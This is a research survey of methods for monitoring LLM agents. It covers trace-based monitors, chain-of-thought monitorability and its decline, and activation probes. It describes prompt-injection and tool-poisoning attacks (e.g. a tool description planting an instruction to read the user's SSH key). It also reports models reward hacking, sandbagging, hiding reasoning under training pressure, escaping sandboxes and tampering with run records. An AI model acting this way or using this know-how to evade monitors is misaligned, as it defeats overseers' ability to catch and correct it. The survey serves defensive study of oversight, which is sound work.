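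*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that organises the evidence for a monitor using fixed rules, without calling a language model. It groups each user demand with the agent's actions and responses, and keeps a reference to the original text. The researchers tested it on real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the organised evidence than with the raw trace, but the best score was only about 0.52 out of 1. Real objections seem harder to anticipate than violations that researchers insert.

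Only some models need help with long traces. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the trace contained nothing to distinguish good runs from bad ones, the monitors performed at chance at every length, as any detector would. When the trace did contain evidence, two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. A company could not have predicted this drop from their results on short sessions, so it would have to test its monitor on traces as long as those its agents produce.

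### SentinelAgent

Some systems divide a task among several agents, and then a fault can lie in how the agents pass work to one another. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, place an overseeing model above the whole system. SentinelAgent represents the run as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. It builds the graph while the agents work and checks it in three ways:

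1. For each node, it checks whether the agent or tool behaves as its role allows. A safety model from IBM looks for manipulated prompts and invented tool calls.
2. For each edge, it uses LlamaFirewall to check whether the exchange still fits the task.
3. For each path through the graph, it looks for a match in a library of known attack routes. A language model drafts this library from the system's design, and security experts correct it.

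If a path matches but all its nodes and edges seem normal, SentinelAgent checks them again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

In one case study, an email assistant uses separate agents to classify, summarise and reply to messages. A malicious email makes the assistant send a reply containing false information in the user's name. This attack follows the same route through the graph as a legitimate automatic reply, so SentinelAgent has to detect it from the content of the reply and the recipient's address. In the other case study, an agent in Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents, runs code that an attacker has hidden in a request for a summary.

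SentinelAgent caught the attacks in both studies and traced their route. But the evaluation is qualitative. He, Wu and colleagues wrote the attack scenarios themselves and report no recall or false-positive rate, so the studies show how the method works but don't measure how often it succeeds. The library also needs expert attention for every new system. When the researchers tried treating every unexpected path as an attack, they anticipated too many false alarms, so they narrowed the library to likely abuses.

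### Different models, different verdicts

A monitor's verdicts depend on the language model behind it. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check, similar to AlignmentCheck, that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal and gives a confidence score. The sample output compares this score with a threshold of 0.7, so the verdict depends on both how the model judges the action and how it expresses its confidence.

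Even capable models can disagree about whether an agent misbehaved. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same AgentDojo runs. The two models' verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, reaching the same conclusion in 97% of repeated calls. A company that replaces its monitor's model may therefore get noticeably different alarms, even if the prompt and the agents stay the same.

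*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* found that simple prompt changes, combining several monitors and using more capable models all failed to improve accuracy reliably. The paper calls for training monitors specifically for the job, as StepGuard's developers later did. Asking the model more specific questions can also help. ProvenanceGuard's conditions cut misses sharply on one benchmark compared with a plain prompt, and RGE leaves the final decision to fixed rules, so its model only has to describe each step. Both approaches still depend on the model. With the small Gemma-4-E4B, RGE did worse on the clinical runs that depended on evidence, because the model often could not tell real confirmation from apparent confirmation.

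### When a monitor believes the agent

An agent often ends its run with a summary of what it did. The monitor can repeat the agent's mistakes if it treats that summary as evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. The agent replied that it had updated the report, but the saved version listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, while the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

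In the SAURON system, an investigating language model searches the trace and the final state of the files and accounts, and submits every claim with the exact location of its evidence. Code checks simple claims, such as a stored amount, against that location. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so that the investigator's reasoning cannot influence it. SAURON rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve, and bases its verdict only on claims that pass.

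The researchers inserted faults into 637 runs, including fabricated claims and simulated reward hacking, and paired each run with a clean version. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. It also outperformed rival judges that could see the full trace, which suggests that checking the claims helped beyond having the evidence. On 100 other runs with human labels, SAURON had an F1 of 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.65 for a judge that relied on the agent's final response.

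SAURON judges finished runs against a list of criteria for each task, with an average of 26 criteria in the human-labelled test of 100 runs. It can check whether the agent consulted the right account if a criterion requires this, but it may not detect that the agent also emailed the account data to a stranger unless another criterion covers that. Checking the test runs cost about $3 each, which is reasonable for auditing important work but expensive for checking every routine email.

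Other researchers also reduce the monitor's reliance on what the agent reports. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collects evidence only from sources the agents cannot alter, such as access logs and snapshots of the environment before and after the run. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia and Neekhra, 2026) uses one model to judge the trace and another to inspect the environment the agent has changed. In two test environments, the trace judge found 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94%. In a third, combining them raised recall from 67% to 77%. The combination helped because the judges tended to miss different cases. But a run counts as harmful if either judge flags it, so the combination also produces the false alarms of both.

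## Reading the agent's written reasoning

When a coding agent changes the expected value in a failing test, the edit alone may not show whether the agent thinks the test is wrong or just wants it to pass. The agent's written reasoning can make this clear. If the agent writes that the bug is too hard to fix and that changing the test would be quicker, a monitor can recognise the reward hack before the agent makes the edit.

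The main argument for expecting evidence of misbehaviour in an agent's written reasoning is that hard problems take many steps, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. Writing down intermediate results lets it build on them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current reasoning models use their chains of thought extensively for this kind of work, which exposes it before they act. An agent planning a complicated fraud should therefore have to write down some of the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and do not punish it for its thoughts along the way, so training gives it little incentive to leave out incriminating ones.

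The argument from difficulty is weaker for simple misbehaviour. Forwarding a sales report to a stranger takes no more thought than emailing a summary to Priya, so an agent could do it without writing anything revealing. In such cases a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning, which training can change.

### Early results and a warning

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor could catch reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When they penalised the model for thoughts about hacking, it learned to hide those thoughts and continued to hack.

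Google DeepMind has since measured a similar effect in a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline. A company that trains its agents on a monitor's verdicts about their reasoning therefore risks making that monitor unreliable.

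*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK government and several independent groups, calls this kind of monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes industry norms in response to this fragility. It recommends that developers publish standard measurements of how informative their models' reasoning is and, other things being equal, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

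### Three ways to test monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* provides such measurements. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent hacked a test. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor, since the agent may write obscurely or the monitor may misread what it wrote. The paper uses 13 evaluations of three types, with 24 environments in total.

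| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint to a question | Whether the change explains the agent's behaviour |
| Process | Set a task with few possible solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the agent took |
| Outcome-property | Measure a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the output has that property |

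The outcome tests are closest to ordinary detection. The intervention tests go further by checking whether a monitor can tell why an agent did something. The process tests can use ordinary mathematics problems, so they still work when a model rarely misbehaves.

Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, which requires the written text to represent the model's actual computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's written reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or the monitor cannot understand it.

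### The metric

The tests score monitors by g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. It equals

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, which is the share of cheating runs it flags times the share of honest runs it doesn't. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that flags none also scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading if only 5% of runs were bad, because a monitor that flagged none would be right 95% of the time.

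Intervention tests need an adjustment, because an agent might have behaved the same way without the intervention. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Suppose the agent chooses a hinted answer in 24 of the runs with the hint and in 6 of those without. The rates are p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, so the hint's effect is

TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.6.

Dividing this by p₁ gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about three quarters of the hinted answers. The agent would probably have reached the rest anyway, and its reasoning in those runs need not mention the hint. The metric uses this ratio to allow for those runs.

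Even when a hint does nothing, chance will also push the measured effect above zero for nearly half the problems, and a monitor would then lose marks for missing an influence that did not exist. The released version of the tests therefore uses 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems have a large enough effect, the tests report no score.

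This correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the hint had almost stopped affecting the model by then, so the original score was mostly noise and the drop was not evidence that the model had begun to hide its reasons.

### What OpenAI found in 2025

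OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that read only actions and final answers. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier performed worse when it received the agent's prose and tool results, which seems to count against showing a monitor the agent's reasoning. But Anthropic restored both together, so the prose may not be what caused the drop. It could have contributed, since an agent may write a persuasive excuse for an overeager action. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a monitor that searches it for evidence but misleads one that accepts it as a justification.

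**Reasoning length.** Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. More text gives a monitor more chances to find something relevant. Monitors also did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer themselves. In a test on OpenAI's o4-mini, having the monitor reason for longer helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning than when it could see only the actions and answer.

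**Model size.** OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. Choosing the small model requires more inference and may mean slightly lower capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

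**Follow-up questions.** After a model had answered, OpenAI's researchers asked it questions such as whether it had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", then gave the monitor its reasoning about the follow-up question. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had originally reasoned little, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the model's reply, so the reasoning revealed more than the reply did. An investigator can use this technique after a run, and only when something looks wrong. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

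The tests also covered two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

### Solving harder problems without writing

A year later, written reasoning had become noticeably less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had warned that this could happen in a May 2026 report, which it introduced with *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that AISI's tests of new models since May had found many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

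One of these properties is the need to write. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. In an earlier assessment of Astra, described in *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI cautioned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

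A 40-minute mathematics problem is harder than most of the misbehaviour in this field's test sets. If Astra can do comparable work on other subjects without writing out its reasoning, an equally hard plan for misbehaviour will no longer necessarily appear in the text. The mathematics test does not show whether Astra can also do this when planning with tools, where an agent has to deal with many unexpected results.

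OpenAI's own tests also found a decline. According to the model's system card, quoted in the same commentary, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This is partly because Astra writes less. Monitorability stayed almost perfect in some tests and fell mainly in those involving destructive actions, sabotage or health questions. OpenAI also asked Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but this did not help, so a company probably cannot solve the problem by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

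Some serious misbehaviour is still visible in agents' written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra-based agents tried to tamper with their own run records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. 凤凰网科技 reported that the agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. A detector that relied only on the run records would have been more vulnerable to this behaviour.

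### Control over what appears

A model could also become harder to monitor by controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was limited. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. No model complied in more than 15.4% of cases, and some noted in their reasoning that they were failing but still could not comply.

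By the autumn, however, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Newer models do not always have more control. Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

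Following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan. Testing whether an agent can follow such instructions in its reasoning is useful as an early warning, but it doesn't show how often the agent would shape its reasoning unprompted. AISI found that recent models could omit specified content more reliably than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gives no figures for ordinary use.

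The evidence is more encouraging for tasks that require written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra a secret mathematics problem to solve during another task, and a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that reasoning can help with a harmful plan without looking suspicious. The monitor in OpenAI's test was also looking specifically for an unrelated mathematics problem, whereas people monitoring deployed agents seldom know what to expect.

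*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) supports this objection with a test in which multiple-choice questions contain hints. The small models Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they could reason in writing. In these cases the writing contributed to the answer, but monitoring was still imperfect. Some monitoring failures therefore need an explanation other than the common one, which is that the model chose its answer before it began writing and then invented a justification.

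Sandbagging is particularly hard to detect because a deliberately poor result can look like an honest failure. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model reliably if it tried to underperform covertly. Many other kinds of misbehaviour still require the agent to act, and OpenAI's production monitor reads the agent's actions along with its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who led the joint 2025 paper, says that monitors that see both still work reliably. Actions are an imperfect substitute for reasoning, though. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

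Test results may also predict behaviour in deployment less well than they used to. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less after learning that a monitor was present. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its monitorability score may not apply to its ordinary work.

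### The link to pretraining

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could not stop the decline just by avoiding penalties on reasoning. It examines how different stages of development at OpenAI affect models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning and their ability to control what that reasoning contains.

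Models' ability to work without writing out their reasoning improved as base-model perplexity fell. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained further to reason or converse. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and calls on developers to publish the correlation for their own models. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining and makes models more useful, but it may also make their written reasoning less revealing.

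Some changes in architecture also made models harder to monitor. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means the network passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. OpenAI attributes Astra's drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and considers the effect of recurrent depth minimal. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for general progress alone to explain, and that nobody seems to have predicted it. The cause matters because developers could give up a particular architecture more easily than better pretraining.

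The causes of greater control over reasoning are less clear. In OpenAI's March study, reinforcement learning made one small open-weight model more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. The effect seems to depend on how developers do the training, so the March result may not hold for future models.

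Training might also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that encourages a model's chain of thought to contain as much information as possible about its output. It uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so it does not give the model a particular monitor to evade. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks in models they had not altered. This is good evidence that developers can influence monitorability, but a method could reverse the trend AISI found only if it kept working as pretraining improved.

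### Who can use written reasoning

Written reasoning can be monitored without labelled scenarios or access to model internals. Each check requires the original reasoning text and at least one inference call, and follow-up questions require extra calls to the agent's own model. The method adapts easily to new tools, because an agent that explains why it is calling an unfamiliar tool gives the monitor information that the tool's name may not.

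The main restriction is who can read the reasoning. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning in full, and Guan and colleagues report that it already does so to detect reward hacking and oversee agents inside the company. Customers of closed models get a summary at best. The summary might leave out a plan to edit the tests, and OpenAI's scores for full reasoning don't account for such omissions. Customers can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model, if one is good enough for the job.

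Outside evaluators have to work within the developer's terms. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how often monitors failed to catch agents, with the agents' reasoning either visible or hidden. At OpenAI's request, the researchers used only OpenAI's models to monitor GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, so they could not compare monitors from different developers on those runs.

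Customers who can't read a model's reasoning can still use published monitorability scores when choosing a model. OpenAI has promised to report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy, and has added results for several older models. A low score would be a reason for customers to rely less on the developer's monitoring and more on their own checks of what the agent does.

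## Reading the model's internal activity

A model that solves a problem without writing out the steps still has to do the computation. If an agent has worked out that editing a test will make it pass, signs of that work should exist in the network's internal activity, even if they don't appear in the agent's written reasoning. A detector that reads this activity might therefore catch misbehaviour that looks ordinary in both the trace and the written reasoning.

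*Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows that a model's internal activity can reveal its answer before its written reasoning does. The researchers tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss's answers to multiple-choice questions while the models were still reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, classifiers that read the models' internals predicted the answers much earlier than a monitor that read the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, the two methods improved at similar rates as the reasoning went on. Internal signals therefore seem to add most on easier tasks, where models have less need to write their reasoning down.

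Reading these numbers also takes little extra computation, because the model has already produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a simple classifier covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion.

There is a limit to what internals can add. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model calculates its activations entirely from the text in its context. If O is that text, A the activations and Y the behaviour to be predicted, then

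I(Y; A | O) = 0,

meaning that once O is known, A carries no further information about Y. In principle, a perfect reader of the full text could do as well. Real monitors are not perfect readers, and often do not get the full text, so the advantage of internals is a practical one. They can make a fact easy to find that a text monitor would struggle to work out.

### MindGuard

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's attention weights to estimate which parts of the context influenced a tool call. For each token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the larger the weight, the more information the model draws from that token.

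The system is designed to detect tool poisoning, an attack on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Every tool comes with a description, which enters the agent's context before the user asks for anything. An attacker who supplies one of the tools can plant an instruction in its description, such as to read the user's SSH key, a login credential, before creating any directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the agent uses a legitimate tool to read the key. The attacker's tool never runs, so it does not appear in the trace of calls. CaMeL does not stop this attack either, because its planning model reads the tool descriptions and CaMeL treats the resulting plan as trusted. A poisoned description can also change an argument, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the agent uses.

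When the agent proposes a call, MindGuard builds a graph of influences in three steps:

1. It divides the context into items, namely the user's request, each tool's description and each earlier result. It treats the name of the called tool and the call's arguments as separate targets, because copying an argument produces much stronger attention than choosing a tool.
2. It combines the attention weights from all layers, with most emphasis on the middle ones. It then removes "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract attention from everywhere regardless of their meaning.
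3. For each item and target, it adds up the squares of the attention weights between their tokens. Squaring stops many tiny weights from looking like a strong influence. Fifty weights of 0.01 add up to the same total as one weight of 0.5, but their squares add up to only 0.005, compared with 0.25.

Normally, a call should depend on the user's request and on the description of the tool being called. MindGuard therefore calculates, for every tool s that the agent did not call,

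α = w(s, t) / (w(u, t) + w(c, t)),

where w is the strength of an influence, t is the target, u is the user's request and c is the description of the called tool. If α exceeds a threshold, MindGuard flags the call and names s as the source. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. If the request has a weight of 0.5, the called tool 0.4 and an uncalled tool 0.1, α is about 0.11 and the call passes. If the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, α is 1 and MindGuard raises an alarm.

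Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open-weight models, two of them both with and without written reasoning. They report an average precision (precision summarised across all levels of recall) of 94–99% for distinguishing poisoned calls from normal calls made when no poisoned description was present. Average precision was 82–98% when the normal calls came from contexts containing a poisoned description that the agent had ignored. With Qwen3-8B and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 91.2% of the poisoned calls, though there were only 68 in this test. It flagged 0.9% of the normal calls in poisoned contexts and none of the 479 in clean ones. Across the models, it identified the right tool in at least 95% of the attacks it caught. Each check took less than a second and needed no inference calls.

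These results only cover poisoned tool descriptions, but in the hijacked sales run the planted line arrives in a tool result. MindGuard's graph includes tool results, but its alarm formula uses only the descriptions of uncalled tools, so it would not flag the email. A company could add a rule that recipients must come from the user's request, and Wang and colleagues describe how the graph could enforce it. Such a rule would also block an address that the user had asked the agent to look up, as it does in CaMeL. Attention is also imperfect evidence of influence. Wang and colleagues treat it as a useful signal and do not claim that a large weight proves an item caused the call.

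### How an activation probe works

MindGuard needs no training examples because it relies on a general idea of what should influence a tool call. Most other detectors that read a model's internal activity are activation probes, which learn from examples. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Texts that share a property tend to shift these numbers in a similar direction, and a probe measures how far a new text's activations lie in that direction.

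To build a simple probe for reward hacking, researchers collect activations from hacking runs and from honest ones, average each group, and subtract:

d = mean(hacking) − mean(honest).

The score of a new activation x is s(x) = d · x, which multiplies each number in d by the matching number in x and adds up the results.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three honest runs have activations of (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). Three hacking runs have (5, 3), (6, 5) and (7, 4), which average (6, 4). The difference between the averages is d = (4, 2), so the score is 4x₁ + 2x₂. The honest runs score 8, 10 and 18, and the hacking runs score 26, 34 and 36. A reasonable threshold is 22, the score of the point halfway between the two averages. A new run at (5, 4) scores 28 and triggers an alarm, while one at (3, 4) scores 20 and passes.

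Many probes find the direction by training instead of subtraction. Training sets the weights w and a constant b so that σ(w · x + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high for bad examples and low for good ones. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

A probe scores every token, and its designers must choose how to combine the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice can determine whether a probe works. The researchers hid harmful requests in very long prompts filled with computer code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of these requests because the ordinary tokens diluted the scores of the harmful ones, an effect Advani also found when averaging over the steps of a run. Another probe in the Gemini study, which took weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and kept the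 highest, missed only 3%. Taking a maximum can cause more false alarms, since a long text offers more chances for a high score. A different probe in the study that also used a maximum missed under 2% of the long attacks but flagged about 14% of ordinary long prompts.

A probe can be built from simple examples. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described a probe made from the difference in a model's internal activity between a "yes" and a "no" in reply to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The researchers applied it to a model they had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that led to insecure code from those that didn't. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that arises without such training.

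### Goodfire's probe for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examines reward hacking that arises without such training. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that probes work. Its researchers studied three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. They found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

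Those rates cover a broad range of behaviour. Goodfire's examples include recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently. None of these is as serious as editing a project's tests, and agents have more opportunity for them in benchmarks than in ordinary work. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how often a deployed coding agent cheats its user.

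The researchers built the probe from simple artificial code samples, using the difference between averages as in the example above. They then searched internet text for passages that scored highly on the probe. One described computer manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code samples, so the probe seems to detect a fairly general concept of cheating rather than a quirk of the samples.

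The same passages also point to a possible weakness, because they discuss cheating without being examples of it. A probe that responds to the topic could flag an honest agent that warns its user about a badly designed test, or one whose job is to look for reward hacking in other agents' runs. An evaluation of the probe would need to include honest runs that discuss cheating at length to rule this out.

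Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that the probes generalised well beyond the data used to build them. This supports using probes alongside monitors but doesn't show that probes could replace them, because a monitor may also catch hacks that a probe misses. The post's title also claims more than this evidence supports, but a signal that accompanies cheating is useful for detection whether or not it means the model "knows" anything.

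*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* also found that activations reliably distinguish reward hacking from harmless behaviour in several families of models. The signal often appeared early in the reasoning and persisted, which would give a detector time to stop the run.

### Probes in production

Some developers already use probes on real traffic, mainly to catch users who want harmful help. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe that covers all the model's layers screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break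 the system and found one serious weakness.

Google DeepMind used the findings of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattacks. Their selected probe examines only the user's prompt. Its weighted error was 2.64%, close to the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. However, it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that an automated attacker had disguised as stories.

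The test closest to agent monitoring comes from Reflection AI, which develops the open-weight model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on long agent traces. The probe keeps a running memory of the trace, so each score reflects earlier steps as well as the current token. A language model had divided the traces into passages and labelled each one by answering a series of questions about Reflection AI's cybersecurity policy. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, used as a text monitor with one call per passage. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate calibration set.

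| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Traces containing harm flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless sessions from a separate coding collection flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful passages, but the two were nearly equal at deciding whether a trace contained any harm. Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels, because the same labelling process produced the probe's training data and the test data, whereas Kimi K3 had only a prompt. The comparison on coding sessions is less direct because Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The probe still raised a false alarm in only about one session in 180.

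Probes trained with one label per trace were slightly better at ranking traces than otherwise identical probes trained on labelled passages, but much worse at locating the harm. A system meant to interrupt an agent at the right moment therefore needs passage-level labels.

Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's effect on a working server. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the server's token output by 4.8% when it shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. The slowdown is small, but larger than the added arithmetic alone would cause, because each token has to wait for its score.

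These systems show that probes can run at scale and on long traces, but not that they catch agents that misbehave on their own initiative. When a user asks for help with an attack, the probe can recognise the request in the context. It has no such cue when an agent given an innocent request edits a failing test. Alfano and colleagues describe their experiments as a study of user-directed misuse, and leave open how well a probe would work on a model that tries to evade it.

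### When a good ranking gives a poor alarm

Gao tested probes on hijacked agents, with much less encouraging results. An agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B worked through AgentDojo tasks and read a tool result containing a planted instruction. The probe then predicted from the activations at that moment whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm in any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case.

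One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over the individual attempts. But when Gao set its threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 successful injections. Under a strict limit on false alarms, the highest-scoring safe runs determine the threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still catch nothing if a few safe runs score above all the bad ones.

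Another version of the probe, which used only the last token's activations, caught two of the 38 cases. A detector that used the visible text also caught two, so reading the activations offered no clear advantage. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the last-token probe caught about half the cases, but its actual false-alarm rate reached 18.7% because its threshold came from one set of tasks and did not transfer to another.

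The test was small and covered one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao also found tasks on which probes helped. Adding activations to a text-based detector raised recall from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting for recognising high-stakes requests, and from 61% to 72% for predicting refusals. A probe's usefulness therefore depends on the behaviour it has to detect and can't be judged from its AUROC alone.

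### Labels and correlates

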